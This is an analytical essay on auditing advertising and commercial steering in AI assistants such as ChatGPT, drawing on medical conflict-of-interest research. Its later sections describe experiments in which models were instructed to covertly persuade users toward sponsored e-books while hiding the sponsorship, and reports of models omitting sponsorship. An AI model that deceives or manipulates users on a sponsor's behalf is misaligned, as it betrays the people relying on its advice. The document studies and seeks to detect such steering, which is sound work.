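Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, used similar software but did not log in. They put 117 shopping questions that real people had typed to chatbots three times each to the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, to the two companies' developer interfaces (APIs) and to Google Search. Each ChatGPT or Gemini website session started in a fresh browser with no history and connected through a Dutch home internet address. Two ChatGPT answers to the same question, typically a few hours apart, had a Jaccard index of only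 0.178 for the products they recommended. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the software counted different names for the same phone as different products.

APIs are easier to automate than websites, but they are a poor substitute in these audits. When ChatGPT's ads began, API users didn't see them, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. The advice may differ too. When ChatGPT's website and API were asked the same question at almost the same moment, the sites they cited overlapped by 12 percent on average. Two answers from the website overlapped by only 26 percent, so random variation explains much of the mismatch between the website and the API, but probably not all of it. The API cited manufacturers more often than the website did, and technology reviews less often. The two may also have used different models, since the logged-out website didn't identify its model.

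OpenAI limited its first ad test to logged-in adults on the Free and Go plans, so an auditor who wants to record ads can't rely on logged-out sessions and has to maintain realistic accounts.

### Where simulated accounts fail

A company may detect that an audit is automated and block the auditor's account. It also has a reason to withhold ads from suspected bots, since advertisers don't want to pay to show ads to bots. If it does, the auditor will record too few ads and might mistake an advertiser for a brand that doesn't advertise.

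A new account also lacks the history that helps determine which ads real users see. *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it matches ads to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and interactions with ads. Advertisers can also upload lists of email addresses or phone numbers and show ads to the ChatGPT users who match, according to *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises tests by 404 Media. OpenAI requires at least 25,000 matched users for this. An airline could use such a list to reach its existing customers, but the list would not include simulated accounts.

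Giving accounts realistic histories creates another problem. If one account belongs to an imaginary student who asks about cheap meals and another to an imaginary lawyer who asks about hotels, any difference in their ads could come from the profiles or from the questions. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, separate the two by keeping the behaviour π fixed and changing only the profile that the platform sees, from s₀ to s₁:

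Δ = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

Here Y is whatever the auditor measures, such as the share of answers that recommend a brand, and E is its average. The researchers tried this on the social network X with 1,120 accounts. An AI model controlled each account according to one of 14 fixed personalities, while the researchers varied the account's age, gender or location. These changes had little effect when averaged over all personalities. But within single personalities, significant effects were about twice as common as expected by chance, and some pointed in opposite directions. An auditor of an assistant could likewise find no average effect of advertising even though the advertising steers some kinds of user.

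Profiles can also change recommendations without any advertising. The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026) describes 325,000 tests by researchers at Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University, in which Claude Opus 4.8 recommended wealthy users flights costing $198 more on average than those it recommended to low-income users. Auditors therefore have to keep the mix of profiles the same across plans as well as over time.

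### Who sees ads in ChatGPT

Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* on August 5, 2026. They created 91 simulated accounts to represent people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups, based on neighbourhood demographics. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the accounts used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, or fewer than three ads per hundred conversations. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that, in the same study, ads were most common when the accounts asked for product recommendations, appearing in 10 to 14 percent of those sessions.

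Accounts from neighbourhoods with lower incomes received more ads. Each additional $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of an ad by 0.98, so a difference of $50,000 multiplied them by about 0.36. For example, if accounts from a neighbourhood with a median income of $50,000 saw ads in 4 percent of conversations, accounts from one with a median income of $100,000 would see them in about 1.5 percent. The researchers found no significant relationship between race and ads, but they caution that their sample was too small to settle the question.

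The study can't explain the income gap. Advertisers may have targeted poorer users, or the simulated accounts may have had different kinds of conversation. The gap complicates tests for steering because accounts that see many ads differ in income from those that see few. If poorer accounts see more ads and are also recommended cheaper products, budget brands that advertise will appear to benefit from their ads even if the ads don't affect the recommendations.

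The ads promoted companies more often than particular products, and retail and information companies placed about 57 percent of them. All the ads were clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers on the page, but this doesn't establish that the answers would have been the same without the ads. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) likewise present *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* as a study of who sees ads.

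### How often advertisers appear in the answer

A study by SE Ranking comes closer to the question of steering. The company sells software that tracks how visible businesses are in search engines and AI answers, and it now also tracks ads in ChatGPT. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026) reports that on July 23, 2026, SE Ranking collected ChatGPT's answers to 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States, spread evenly over 20 subjects. It found an ad below 12,974 of the answers (25.94 percent) and identified 1,159 advertisers.

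For each ad, SE Ranking checked whether the advertiser also appeared in the answer above it. The answer mentioned the advertiser's brand in 4.44 percent of cases and cited its website in 3.63 percent. It cited the ad's exact landing page in only 12 cases. In Google's AI Mode, the advertiser's website was among the sources in 11.53 percent of cases. Companies that buy search ads may also have pages that rank well in search, so the higher figure isn't evidence that Google favours its advertisers.

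If only 4.44 percent of these answers mention the advertiser, the ads can't have increased such mentions by more than 4.44 percentage points on average. But SE Ranking goes too far when it tells advertisers not to expect ads to improve their visibility in the answer. If the answers would have mentioned those brands 2 percent of the time without the ads, advertising would have more than doubled the rate. The effect could also be large for a few advertisers even if the average is small, and the average doesn't cover answers that favour an advertiser without showing its ad.

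Some of the low overlap comes from poor matching of ads to prompts. About one ad in seven was no more relevant to its prompt than an ad chosen at random. For example, ChatGPT showed an ad for an electricity company below an answer about newspaper subscriptions, which had little reason to mention that company. SE Ranking also has a commercial interest in its conclusion, because it sells tools to companies that want to appear in answers without paying for ads.

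SE Ranking's data could provide a rough version of the missing comparison with answers that didn't carry the ad. Booking.com placed 62.57 percent of the travel ads, which would be about 234 of roughly 2,500 travel prompts, while more than 2,100 had no ad. SE Ranking could check how often ChatGPT recommended Booking.com in each group. A higher rate in answers with the ad wouldn't by itself show steering, because Booking.com's ads probably appeared mostly on questions about hotels, where ChatGPT would be more likely to mention it anyway.

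Asking one question repeatedly would remove that problem, because the same prompt can produce an ad in one session and none in another. But it would leave a subtler problem. OpenAI selects ads using several turns of the conversation (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*), so a later ad could result from what an earlier answer mentioned.

### A design for testing the answers

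A stronger audit starts with a list of brands and records their ads before looking at recommendations. Every week, the auditor asks a fixed set of questions from the same kinds of account, noting which brands advertise and when each started. Public collections of ads, such as the ChatGPT Ads Library that *CHO-Bench* (2026) cites, may help fill gaps. The software has to monitor the whole page because, according to Schoon's *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (2026), OpenAI has begun testing ads that appear while ChatGPT is still working on its answer.

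An auditor can easily miss rare ads. If a brand's ad appears in 1 percent of relevant conversations, the auditor needs about 300 such conversations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. An ad first seen in June may therefore belong to a campaign that began in May, so the auditor should exclude the weeks just before the first sighting from the analysis or ask the advertiser when the campaign began.

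Next, the auditor measures how often the assistant recommends each brand in answer to relevant questions. The auditor should compare advertisers with brands that don't advertise and are in other product categories. Suppose an assistant names one coffee machine per answer, and an ad for Aster moves 3 percent of answers to it from Birch, which doesn't advertise. Aster gains 3 points and Birch loses 3, so subtracting Birch's change from Aster's would give 6 points, twice the real gain.

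With these records the auditor can calculate a difference-in-differences, as in the studies of doctors. ChatGPT's paid plans above Go have no ads, which allows a further subtraction. The result is a triple difference:

effect = [(A₁ − A₀) − (U₁ − U₀)] on the plan with ads − [(A₁ − A₀) − (U₁ − U₀)] on the plan without ads

A is the recommendation rate for brands that start advertising and U is the rate for brands that don't. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the campaigns begin. The figures below are invented.

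| Plan and brands | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ads, advertised brands | 20% | 29% | +9 |
| With ads, unadvertised brands | 20% | 22% | +2 |
| Without ads, advertised brands | 22% | 27% | +5 |
| Without ads, unadvertised brands | 21% | 22% | +1 |

On the plan with ads, the advertised brands gained 7 points more than the others. They also gained 4 points more on the plan without ads, perhaps because these companies launched new products, improved their web pages or bought television ads at the same time. The triple difference is 7 − 4, or 3 points.

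With the extra subtraction, advertised and unadvertised brands no longer need to follow parallel trends. The auditor only has to assume that, without the ads, the gap between them would have changed by the same amount on both plans. The auditor can use weekly data from before the campaigns to check whether the gap changed equally on both plans during that period.

The estimate needs a much larger sample because it combines random error from eight averages. Detecting the 3-point effect with 80 percent probability would take about 12,200 independent answers for each average, or nearly 98,000 in total. Lurie and her colleagues collected more conversations than that, so the scale is feasible. But, as with the medical cases in the drug-ad study, extra answers can't make up for having too few brands.

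### Countries that received ads later

A country without ads can replace the plan without ads in the formula. The advantage is that people in both countries can use the same free plan. After the US launch in February, OpenAI announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In August it expanded advertising to 31 European markets, according to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues. If American advertisers gained recommendations in the United States in February but gained them in Canada only after the Canadian pilot began, a general improvement in their products would be unlikely to explain the gains.

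The auditor would have to use brands that sell in both countries under similar conditions. Ads were in 89 countries by October, so this comparison is also becoming harder, unless somebody saved enough answers from before each launch. An auditor could still compare answers from before and after individual brands start new campaigns.

### What the triple difference can miss

If OpenAI trained a model to favour its advertisers and used it on every plan, the model would recommend them more often on all plans. In the invented example, the 4-point gain on the plan without ads could be steering of this kind. If so, the true total would be 7 points, but the triple difference would be only 3. Auditors should therefore publish the result for each plan as well as the triple difference. Testing a rival company's assistant is also a useful check. If the gain appeared only in ChatGPT, the auditor would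 have reason to suspect the model, but as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* points out, outsiders can't examine the training data.

The plans may also use different models. A constant difference between them doesn't bias the estimate, because the formula compares changes. But if OpenAI replaces the model on the free plan during the campaign, and the new model recommends the advertised brands more often for unrelated reasons, the triple difference will wrongly include that increase in the estimated effect of the ads. Simulated accounts can't always reveal such a switch.

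Product updates can also coincide with the start of advertising. The marketing agency Seer Interactive found that the average number of sources ChatGPT cited per answer rose from 5.7 to 10.4 beginning on December 1, 2025, 46 days before OpenAI announced its ads. In *ChatGPT changed their algorithm 46 days before announcing ads*, Seer Interactive treats this as proof of secret preparation, but an ordinary improvement to ChatGPT's web search would explain it just as well. Someone who compared answers from November with answers from February might have blamed the ads for a change that began more than two months before they did.

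To reduce this risk, an auditor can study many brands that start advertising in different weeks. A single update is unlikely to produce dozens of separate jumps in recommendations, each at the start of a brand's own campaign. Dates on which many brands start together are less useful. Writesonic, a company that sells AI marketing software, measured ads on 47.7 percent of its prompts around May 26 and didn't know whether the rate would last. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI made four changes between March and August to its rules on who may advertise. A rule change can bring in a whole industry at once, so the auditor should avoid comparing a newly admitted industry with one that was already advertising.

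### When advertisers are the brands nobody recommends

Drug companies often paid doctors who already prescribed their drugs, which made payments look more effective than they were. Advertisers in an assistant may do the opposite, because a brand that ChatGPT already recommends in most answers has less reason to buy space below them than a brand it doesn't recommend, which may have no other way to reach those users. The low overlap in SE Ranking's study fits this pattern, although bad matching would also produce it.

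If the brands that advertise are ones an assistant would otherwise rarely recommend, comparing them with other brands will understate advertising's influence, as it did with the cardiologists who received meals from statin makers. Suppose advertising raises a brand from 2 to 5 percent of answers, while brands that don't advertise appear in 10 percent. The advertiser would still look less favoured, even though advertising had more than doubled its recommendations.

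Comparing each brand with its own past solves that problem but can create the opposite error. Suppose a bad review cuts a brand's recommendation rate from 20 to 14 percent, and the company then starts advertising. If the rate returns to 20 percent as the review loses influence, the ads will appear to have added 6 points. Earlier data would reveal the dip, and the plan without ads should show the same recovery, so the triple difference would remove the recovery from the estimated effect of the ads.

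### Letting the auditor control the ads

All of these problems shrink if the auditor randomly assigns which accounts see ads. When advertising began, users of ChatGPT's free plan could turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages, according to Search Engine World's *OpenAI Starts Showing Ads in ChatGPT, a New Frontier for Paid Search*. An auditor could open 200 free accounts, turn ads off in a random half and ask the same questions from every account. If ChatGPT recommended advertised brands more often to the accounts with ads, the ad setting would have caused it. The auditor should first confirm that turning ads off doesn't also change the model.

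The same accounts could test whether ads affect later answers in a conversation. Before the launch, people found a line in ChatGPT's page source that referred to answering a user with "additional context of ads shown to the user", according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI quietly lays groundwork for ads in ChatGPT*. This is a good reason to follow each shopping question with another, such as "Which one would you buy?", and to score both answers. The line may never have affected a normal answer, though, and it could belong to the feature that lets users ask about an ad.

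Turning ads off would not reveal a preference for advertisers that applies to every account. An auditor could look for such a preference by randomising which companies advertise. OpenAI has opened a self-serve system for buying ads, described in its *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*. A research group could recruit 60 small companies that have never advertised in ChatGPT, buy ads for a random 30 and track recommendations of all 60 on every plan. Because the 30 are chosen at random, the companies' prospects or past popularity could explain a difference in recommendations between the two groups only by chance.

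SE Ranking's campaign gives an idea of the cost. Over about two weeks, its ads appeared more than 97,000 times and received 1,263 clicks, which would cost roughly $3,800 to $6,300 at the $3 to $5 per click that OpenAI recommends. The company knew when its ads were running, so it could have measured whether ChatGPT recommended SE Ranking more often during those weeks, but it reported only traffic and sign-ups. Thirty campaigns of that size would cost about $110,000 to $190,000. They would test whether ordinary advertisers are recommended more often, but could miss favouritism limited to the largest advertisers or to partners with private contracts.

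## Whether doctors, users and models notice influence

Doctors, shoppers and AI models cannot observe what would have happened without a drug company's lunch or an ad. This makes it difficult to rely on asking doctors whether a lunch changed their prescribing, shoppers whether an assistant pushed a product, or a model whether an ad affected its answer. Asking would still be much easier than buying ads and tracking thousands of answers, which takes months.

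### Doctors who expected no effect

Orlowski and Wateska (1992), in *The effects of pharmaceutical firm enticements on physician prescribing patterns*, compared doctors' expectations with pharmacy records. Drug companies had offered the doctors free trips to symposia at popular holiday resorts. The researchers interviewed ten invited doctors for each symposium, and most of those who attended believed such a trip would not change their prescribing. The records covered two hospital drugs for 22 months before each symposium and 17 months after. Average use rose from 81 to 272 units for one drug and from 34 to 87 for the other. Both changes differed significantly from the pattern at large hospitals nationally.

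The Cato Institute's *Uncertain Diagnosis* makes the usual objection to such studies, that doctors who attend a company's event may already want to change what they prescribe. These doctors may therefore have been right that the trip made no difference, and the study alone doesn't prove otherwise. But the objection doesn't explain why doctors prescribed promoted drugs less when hospitals restricted sales visits.

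Doctors tend to believe that promotion works on other doctors. Steinman and colleagues (2001), in *Of principles and pens*, surveyed 105 residents (doctors in specialist training) at a university programme. Sixty-one percent said promotion didn't influence their own prescribing, but only 16 percent believed the same of other physicians. Any one resident could be an exception to the pattern they see in their colleagues, but a majority can't be. The survey didn't include prescribing records, so it couldn't show which residents were wrong.

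The residents judged gifts mainly by price. The typical resident approved of every inexpensive item but only 60 percent of the expensive ones, and whether an item was educational made little difference. By that standard, the cheap lunches in the prescribing studies would seem harmless. All 13 residents who considered conference lunches inappropriate had accepted them anyway.

Doctors can be sincerely mistaken about whether payments influence them. Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, cites a 2003 article by Dana and Loewenstein as one summary of research suggesting that conflicts of interest usually bias people unintentionally and unconsciously. Cain and Banker's *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020) explains how this can happen. A doctor who prescribes a clearly worse treatment knows it, but when the best treatment is uncertain, a doctor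 can sincerely ask what is best for the patient and settle on the option that also pays. Choices between similar drugs, such as two statins, often involve this uncertainty, so doctors' own accounts are least reliable where payments can most easily influence prescribing.

### Telling people about the conflict

Patients might be able to correct for a doctor's bias if they knew about the money. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this idea with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. The 147 students were either advisers or estimators. Advisers examined six jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's suggested value, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and then guessed its value.

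Estimators guessed how much money was in jars, which held $18.16 on average, and always earned more for accurate guesses, up to $5. One group of advisers earned money on the same terms. The other advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high, up to $5.50. Some of the estimators they advised saw a line in large bold type directly under the advice that disclosed how the adviser earned money. The others didn't learn of the conflict.

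| Average | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the average advice by another $4, but the gap between the advice and the estimators' guesses widened by only about $2.50. Estimators made larger errors when they knew about the conflict. They also earned less, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

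Students in the experiment generally underestimated how much the jars held, so inflated advice sometimes moved their guesses closer to the truth. This is why estimators whose advisers had an undisclosed conflict of interest were no less accurate than those who received honest advice. The results are therefore better evidence of how advisers react to disclosure than of how much a conflict harms the people they advise.

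Advisers could also earn a bonus if the best estimate they privately recorded was accurate. Those with a conflict of interest gave estimates more than $1 higher than the others did, even though they gained only from accuracy on this task. Some may have partly persuaded themselves that the higher values were right, but the difference could be due to chance.

In a second experiment, 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds, and advisers wrote the disclosure by hand. Cain reports that advisers suggested about $204,000 when they gained from accuracy, $236,000 when they had an undisclosed conflict and $255,000 when they had to disclose it. A later direct replication also found that disclosure made advice more biased. It found little or no effect on estimators' accuracy,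 but estimators in the two experiments combined earned less with disclosure.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, studied two reasons advisers might react this way. In strategic exaggeration, the adviser expects the listener to discount the advice and inflates it to compensate. In moral licensing, the adviser feels less guilty about giving biased advice because the listener has been warned.

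### Why a warning doesn't cancel the advice

People find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Cain describes a test in which 112 students answered questions such as how many people lived in the United States, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some also read a warning that the suggestion came from someone trying to make them answer too high, or too low. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

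Disclosure can also put social pressure on the listener. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports six experiments showing that disclosure could reduce trust in advice yet increase the pressure to follow it, because people felt obliged to satisfy the adviser's interest. Cain and Banker add that people don't want to seem distrustful, and that the pressure falls if they can reject the advice unobserved. Someone alone with a chatbot probably feels less of this pressure than a patient facing a doctor.

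Disclosure sometimes raises trust. *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust* (Sah, 2016) studied surgeons who told patients that their specialty might bias them towards surgery. Patients trusted these surgeons more and were more likely to choose surgery. The bias came from training, not from payment, so patients might reasonably have read the admission as a sign of honesty or expertise.

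In *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, Rose, Sah and colleagues found that mailed disclosures increased patients' knowledge of their doctors' financial relationships with industry but didn't significantly change their trust. The trial involved 1,903 patients whose doctors had each earned more than $20,000 from industry in the previous year. Patients may have decided the payments didn't matter, or not known what to do with the information.

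### When disclosure helped

Disclosure works better if advisers can avoid the conflict of interest. *Nothing to Declare* reports three experiments with real money in which disclosure could be beneficial when advisers had that option. An adviser who would rather not disclose a conflict has a reason to refuse the payment. Companies that run assistants can likewise choose whether to carry ads or take commissions. Requiring them to disclose every commercial partner might therefore reduce steering even if users ignored the disclosures.

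People's response to a disclosure also depends on whether they are told that the law requires it. *Disclosures About Disclosures* describes an experiment in which an insurance agent recommended a policy by email. Participants discounted the advice when the agent disclosed a higher commission on that policy. They discounted it further when the email added that the law required the disclosure, presumably because they gave the agent less credit for honesty.

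In other experiments, advice was less biased when estimators got feedback and advisers could build a reputation, when estimators could punish bad advice, or when professional norms put the client first. Cain and Banker object that advisers in these experiments often had to lie outright to profit, and that in some experiments estimators could discover the lie. In medicine, however, a bad result can have many causes, and a biased recommendation is often defensible. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, add that mandatory disclosure can make things worse even when advisers have a reputation to protect, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

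Shoppers who use an assistant also get poor feedback on its recommendations. Someone who buys the recommended laptop may be satisfied with it and never find out that another would have suited them better. An assistant can get a bad reputation for recommending terrible products, but it is much less likely to get one for favouring a sponsor when all the options are good.

### Choosing an e-book with a persuasive assistant

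The most direct test of whether users notice commercial steering by AI is the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues. They recruited 2,012 American e-book readers to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495. A random fifth of the books each person saw were sponsored. Participants used either an ordinary search page or a chat assistant running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

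Each of the five conditions had about 400 participants. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score in the table is the share of the books each participant named that were sponsored, averaged across participants, with anyone who noticed no bias scored as zero.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score |
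|---|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat with the sponsored book first and neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chat with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Chat with instructions to persuade without the user noticing | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

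Switching from search to a neutral chat made no significant difference. The large increase came from the system prompt, which instructed the model to "strongly nudge the user to select sponsored products". In the two conditions without labels, the prompt also included an instruction never to reveal the sponsorship and a claim that participants had consented to deception. The 61.2 percent therefore shows how much these models could steer users when instructed to, but it is little evidence of how often live assistants do so. The choice was also low-stakes, and people may take more care over a laptop or a loan.

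The warning and labels reduced the rate by 5.7 percentage points, but the margin of error runs from a 15.2-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the labels may have helped more than this figure suggests, or not at all. Without labels, the assistant pushed the rate about 41 points above the 20 percent expected by chance. A 15.2-point reduction would therefore remove more than a third of the steering but leave most of it in place. The researchers planned the sample to detect effects of about 10 points. They also ran the labelled condition in February 2026, two weeks after the unlabelled one, so the two groups may have differed slightly.

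Few people noticed the persuasion, and some of those who reported bias were probably guessing. In the neutral chat, about 11 percent reported bias, and only 38 percent of the books they named were sponsored. The instructions to persuade raised the share reporting bias by less than 12 points. But the people who noticed persuasion usually identified its target correctly, and 80 percent of the books they named were sponsored.

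The labels nearly doubled the detection score without changing choices much. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants saw which books had a label but didn't connect the labels with the assistant's arguments. Answers to a follow-up question fit that explanation. Participants could exchange their book for $1, and between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, depending on the condition. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and what the assistant had been doing, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasive conditions, including the one with labels. If the labels had already made the persuasion clear, this information should have mattered less in the labeled condition. However, the researchers also described the study as one about manipulation, which may itself have made people less willing to keep their book.

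### What the conversations contained

Most participants had missed the persuasion, but it was visible in the saved conversations. When the assistant was instructed to persuade, it described sponsored books in 67 more words on average than the others. It also added warnings or doubts to the unsponsored books more often, by 55 percentage points. It rarely made outright false claims. Doubts about the alternatives predicted participants' choices better than praise for the sponsored book did, but this is only a correlation because the models chose their own tactics.

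The models didn't react to labels the way the human advisers had reacted to disclosure. They used nearly the same tactics with and without labels, except that with labels they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. This experiment gives no sign that labels trigger anything in a model like the strategic exaggeration or moral licensing used to explain human behaviour. A company might still feel licensed by labelling its ads and write a pushier system prompt.

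The persuasion was harder to see when it was secret, but it still left traces. The instructions for the covert condition were to keep descriptions similar in length, yet the descriptions of sponsored books were still 29 words longer. A reader of one conversation could easily mistake the extra length for ordinary enthusiasm, but the researchers could recognise it as steering because they had hundreds of conversations, knew which books were sponsored and had chosen those books at random.

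### Detecting ads from the wording

Software might be able to find advertising without a list of sponsors. *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search* (2024) tested detectors on answers from Microsoft Copilot and YouChat into which GPT-4 had inserted ads. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) then tested what happens when advertisers change their style to avoid detection.

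They trained detectors on a newer collection of 44,727 answers, about a third of which contained inserted ads. For the test, they had language models write new ads for the same products and place them in the same answers. Some ads were openly promotional and others covert, and each kind appealed either to emotion or to facts. A covert, factual ad might mention a travel company among several options and cite its low prices. The researchers also replaced the models that wrote the original ads with newer ones.

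| Detector | Ads found, familiar styles | Ads found, covert factual style from newer models | False alarms per 1,000 answers without ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM, which compares neighbouring sentences | 93.8% | 62.7% | about 10 |
| MPNet, which does the same | 92.6% | 59.2% | about 3 |
| Random forest, based on which words appear | 91.4% | 43.0% | about 53 |
| ModernBERT, which classifies each word or part of a word | 99.8% | 98.9% | about 2 |

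The false-alarm figures follow from the detectors' published accuracy. All four detectors performed well on familiar ads, but only ModernBERT stayed reliable when the ads' style and the model writing them changed. The random forest is one of the lightweight methods that could easily run on a phone or laptop, where Heineking and colleagues expect ad blockers to run.

False alarms matter more when ads are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers contain a covert ad. ModernBERT would find about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 20 other answers. The random forest would find 43 and wrongly flag about 530, so more than nine in ten of the answers it flagged would contain no covert ad.

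ModernBERT's results are impressive, but all the ads were artificial. A model added promotional text to each finished answer and left the rest unchanged. Real steering may not insert any text, and it can happen without naming a brand, as in Practice Fusion's pain alert. If an assistant puts a sponsor's laptop first, asks only about its strengths or leaves out a rival, a detector trained on inserted ads may find nothing.

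A detector also can't show whether anyone paid, since an assistant might praise a hotel in the same words with or without a commission. The wording can help an auditor decide which answers to investigate, but evidence of payment has to come from elsewhere.

### Whether models mention the ads they saw

Models could make influence easier to notice by telling users when their input contains an ad, but they mentioned the ad in only 29.9 percent of their free-text answers in the Mount Sinai study of drug ads. They also usually left out the sponsorship in the flight experiments.

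A model's mention of an ad can be useful to the user, but it doesn't measure the ad's influence. The model may mention an ad and reject it, or repeat the ad's arguments without giving their source. Asking the model whether the ad changed its recommendation doesn't settle the question, because a single answer doesn't show what the model would have recommended without the ad. The model's private reasoning may reveal a hidden instruction to favour a sponsor, as it did in the tests by Maier and colleagues, but users of a live product often can't read that reasoning.

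An auditor who controls the input can at least check a model's explanation against the effect measured with paired prompts, but nobody can do the same for a doctor's account of whether a drug company's lunch influenced their prescribing.

### Using weak signals

Users' reports become more informative in large numbers. In the e-book experiment, 10.7 percent of participants reported bias in the neutral chat, compared with 14.6 percent when the assistant covertly persuaded them. With about 400 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance. By the formula used earlier for paired prompts, about 1,100 people in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that large. A company with millions of users could survey that many in a day and compare their answers with those of a random group whose assistant has no commercial instructions. Unprompted complaints would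 be a weaker signal, because the experiment's participants were answering a direct question about bias.

Labels may be more useful to auditors than to shoppers. A saved answer with a "Sponsored" label shows which product had a sponsor and when, so thousands of such answers make up an exposure record. The record is partial because labels don't give the amount paid and many ads have no label, including most of those that Pouryousef and colleagues collected from tool servers. An auditor who relied on labels would wrongly count those ads as unpaid recommendations. In medicine, public payment databases reduce this problem because companies have to report payments whether or not patients are told about them.

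## Payment registers and outside access for assistants

A public register of commercial deals involving AI assistants could be useful even if hardly any users opened it. Companies might make fewer questionable deals if outsiders could see them, and researchers could compare the deals with the assistants' recommendations. Experience with doctors strongly supports the benefit for researchers, but there is weaker support for the idea that publicity reduces steering.

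### What publishing payments changed in medicine

Massachusetts introduced a disclosure law in June 2009, several years before federal reporting began. In *Let the Sunshine In*, Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2020) measured its effect with insurance claims and a difference-in-differences design, comparing doctors in Massachusetts with doctors in neighbouring states that had no such law. Medical Xpress (2020) reports that prescriptions fell in all three drug classes they studied (statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics). Prescriptions for brand-name drugs fell proportionally more than those for generics, as the law's supporters had hoped. But generic prescriptions fell too, and Manchanda warns in Medical Xpress' *Doctors write fewer prescriptions after sunshine laws reveal drug company payments* (2017) that some doctors may have become so cautious that they prescribed too little.

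If the law's only effect had been to stop doctors from choosing a promoted brand over an equivalent generic, generic prescriptions should have risen. The result is also hard to attribute to publicity alone, because Massachusetts restricted some gifts and meals too. Doctors may have changed their prescribing because they had less contact with sales representatives.

Chao and Larkin (2022), in *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure*, found that the effect came mainly from doctors who had prescribed many brand-name drugs before the law, especially drugs with large sales forces. Prescribing began to change before the state had released any payment data, so patients looking up their doctors' payments can't have caused the change. Chao and Larkin suggest that some doctors changed their behaviour to avoid appearing biased. Other doctors did not change their prescribing,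 and UCLA Anderson Review quotes the researchers as saying outright bans may be necessary.

The federal law seems to have done less to reduce the payments themselves. Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2021), in *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians*, found no significant change in payments on average after disclosure spread to all 50 states in 2013. Payments may even have risen for expensive drugs and for doctors who prescribed heavily, and these doctors continued to receive high consulting and speaking fees.

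Few patients use payment registers. When Genevieve Pham-Kanter and colleagues surveyed American adults in 2014, the year the federal database opened, 12 percent knew that payment records were public and 5 percent knew whether their own doctor had received money. Awareness may have grown since, but in the trial, mailed disclosures didn't significantly change patients' trust in their doctors.

Researchers, however, have used the records heavily. One review of the database, described by The Hospitalist, counted $12.1 billion in payments to physicians over nearly a decade. Most of the national prescribing studies would have been impossible without the database. Patients can benefit from this research without knowing that the register exists.

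### Payments that the medical register misses

Open Payments was designed around companies that sell a drug or device and doctors who order it, and medical software often doesn't fit that model. In 2025 David-Dan Nguyen and colleagues looked for payments connected with nearly 850 AI devices that the US drug regulator had authorised. They found payments from 2017 to 2023 for fewer than 10 percent of the devices (Palmer, 2025, *As medical AI use grows, industry payments to providers remain opaque*).

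The reporting rules apply to products that federal health programmes pay for directly and that require the regulator to be notified or give approval. Hospitals often buy AI software as part of a larger system or service, with no separate reimbursement, so its maker may not have to report anything. Many medical AI products never go through the regulator. Some of the manufacturers missing from the database probably paid nobody, but the database doesn't distinguish them from those that paid doctors and had no duty to report it.

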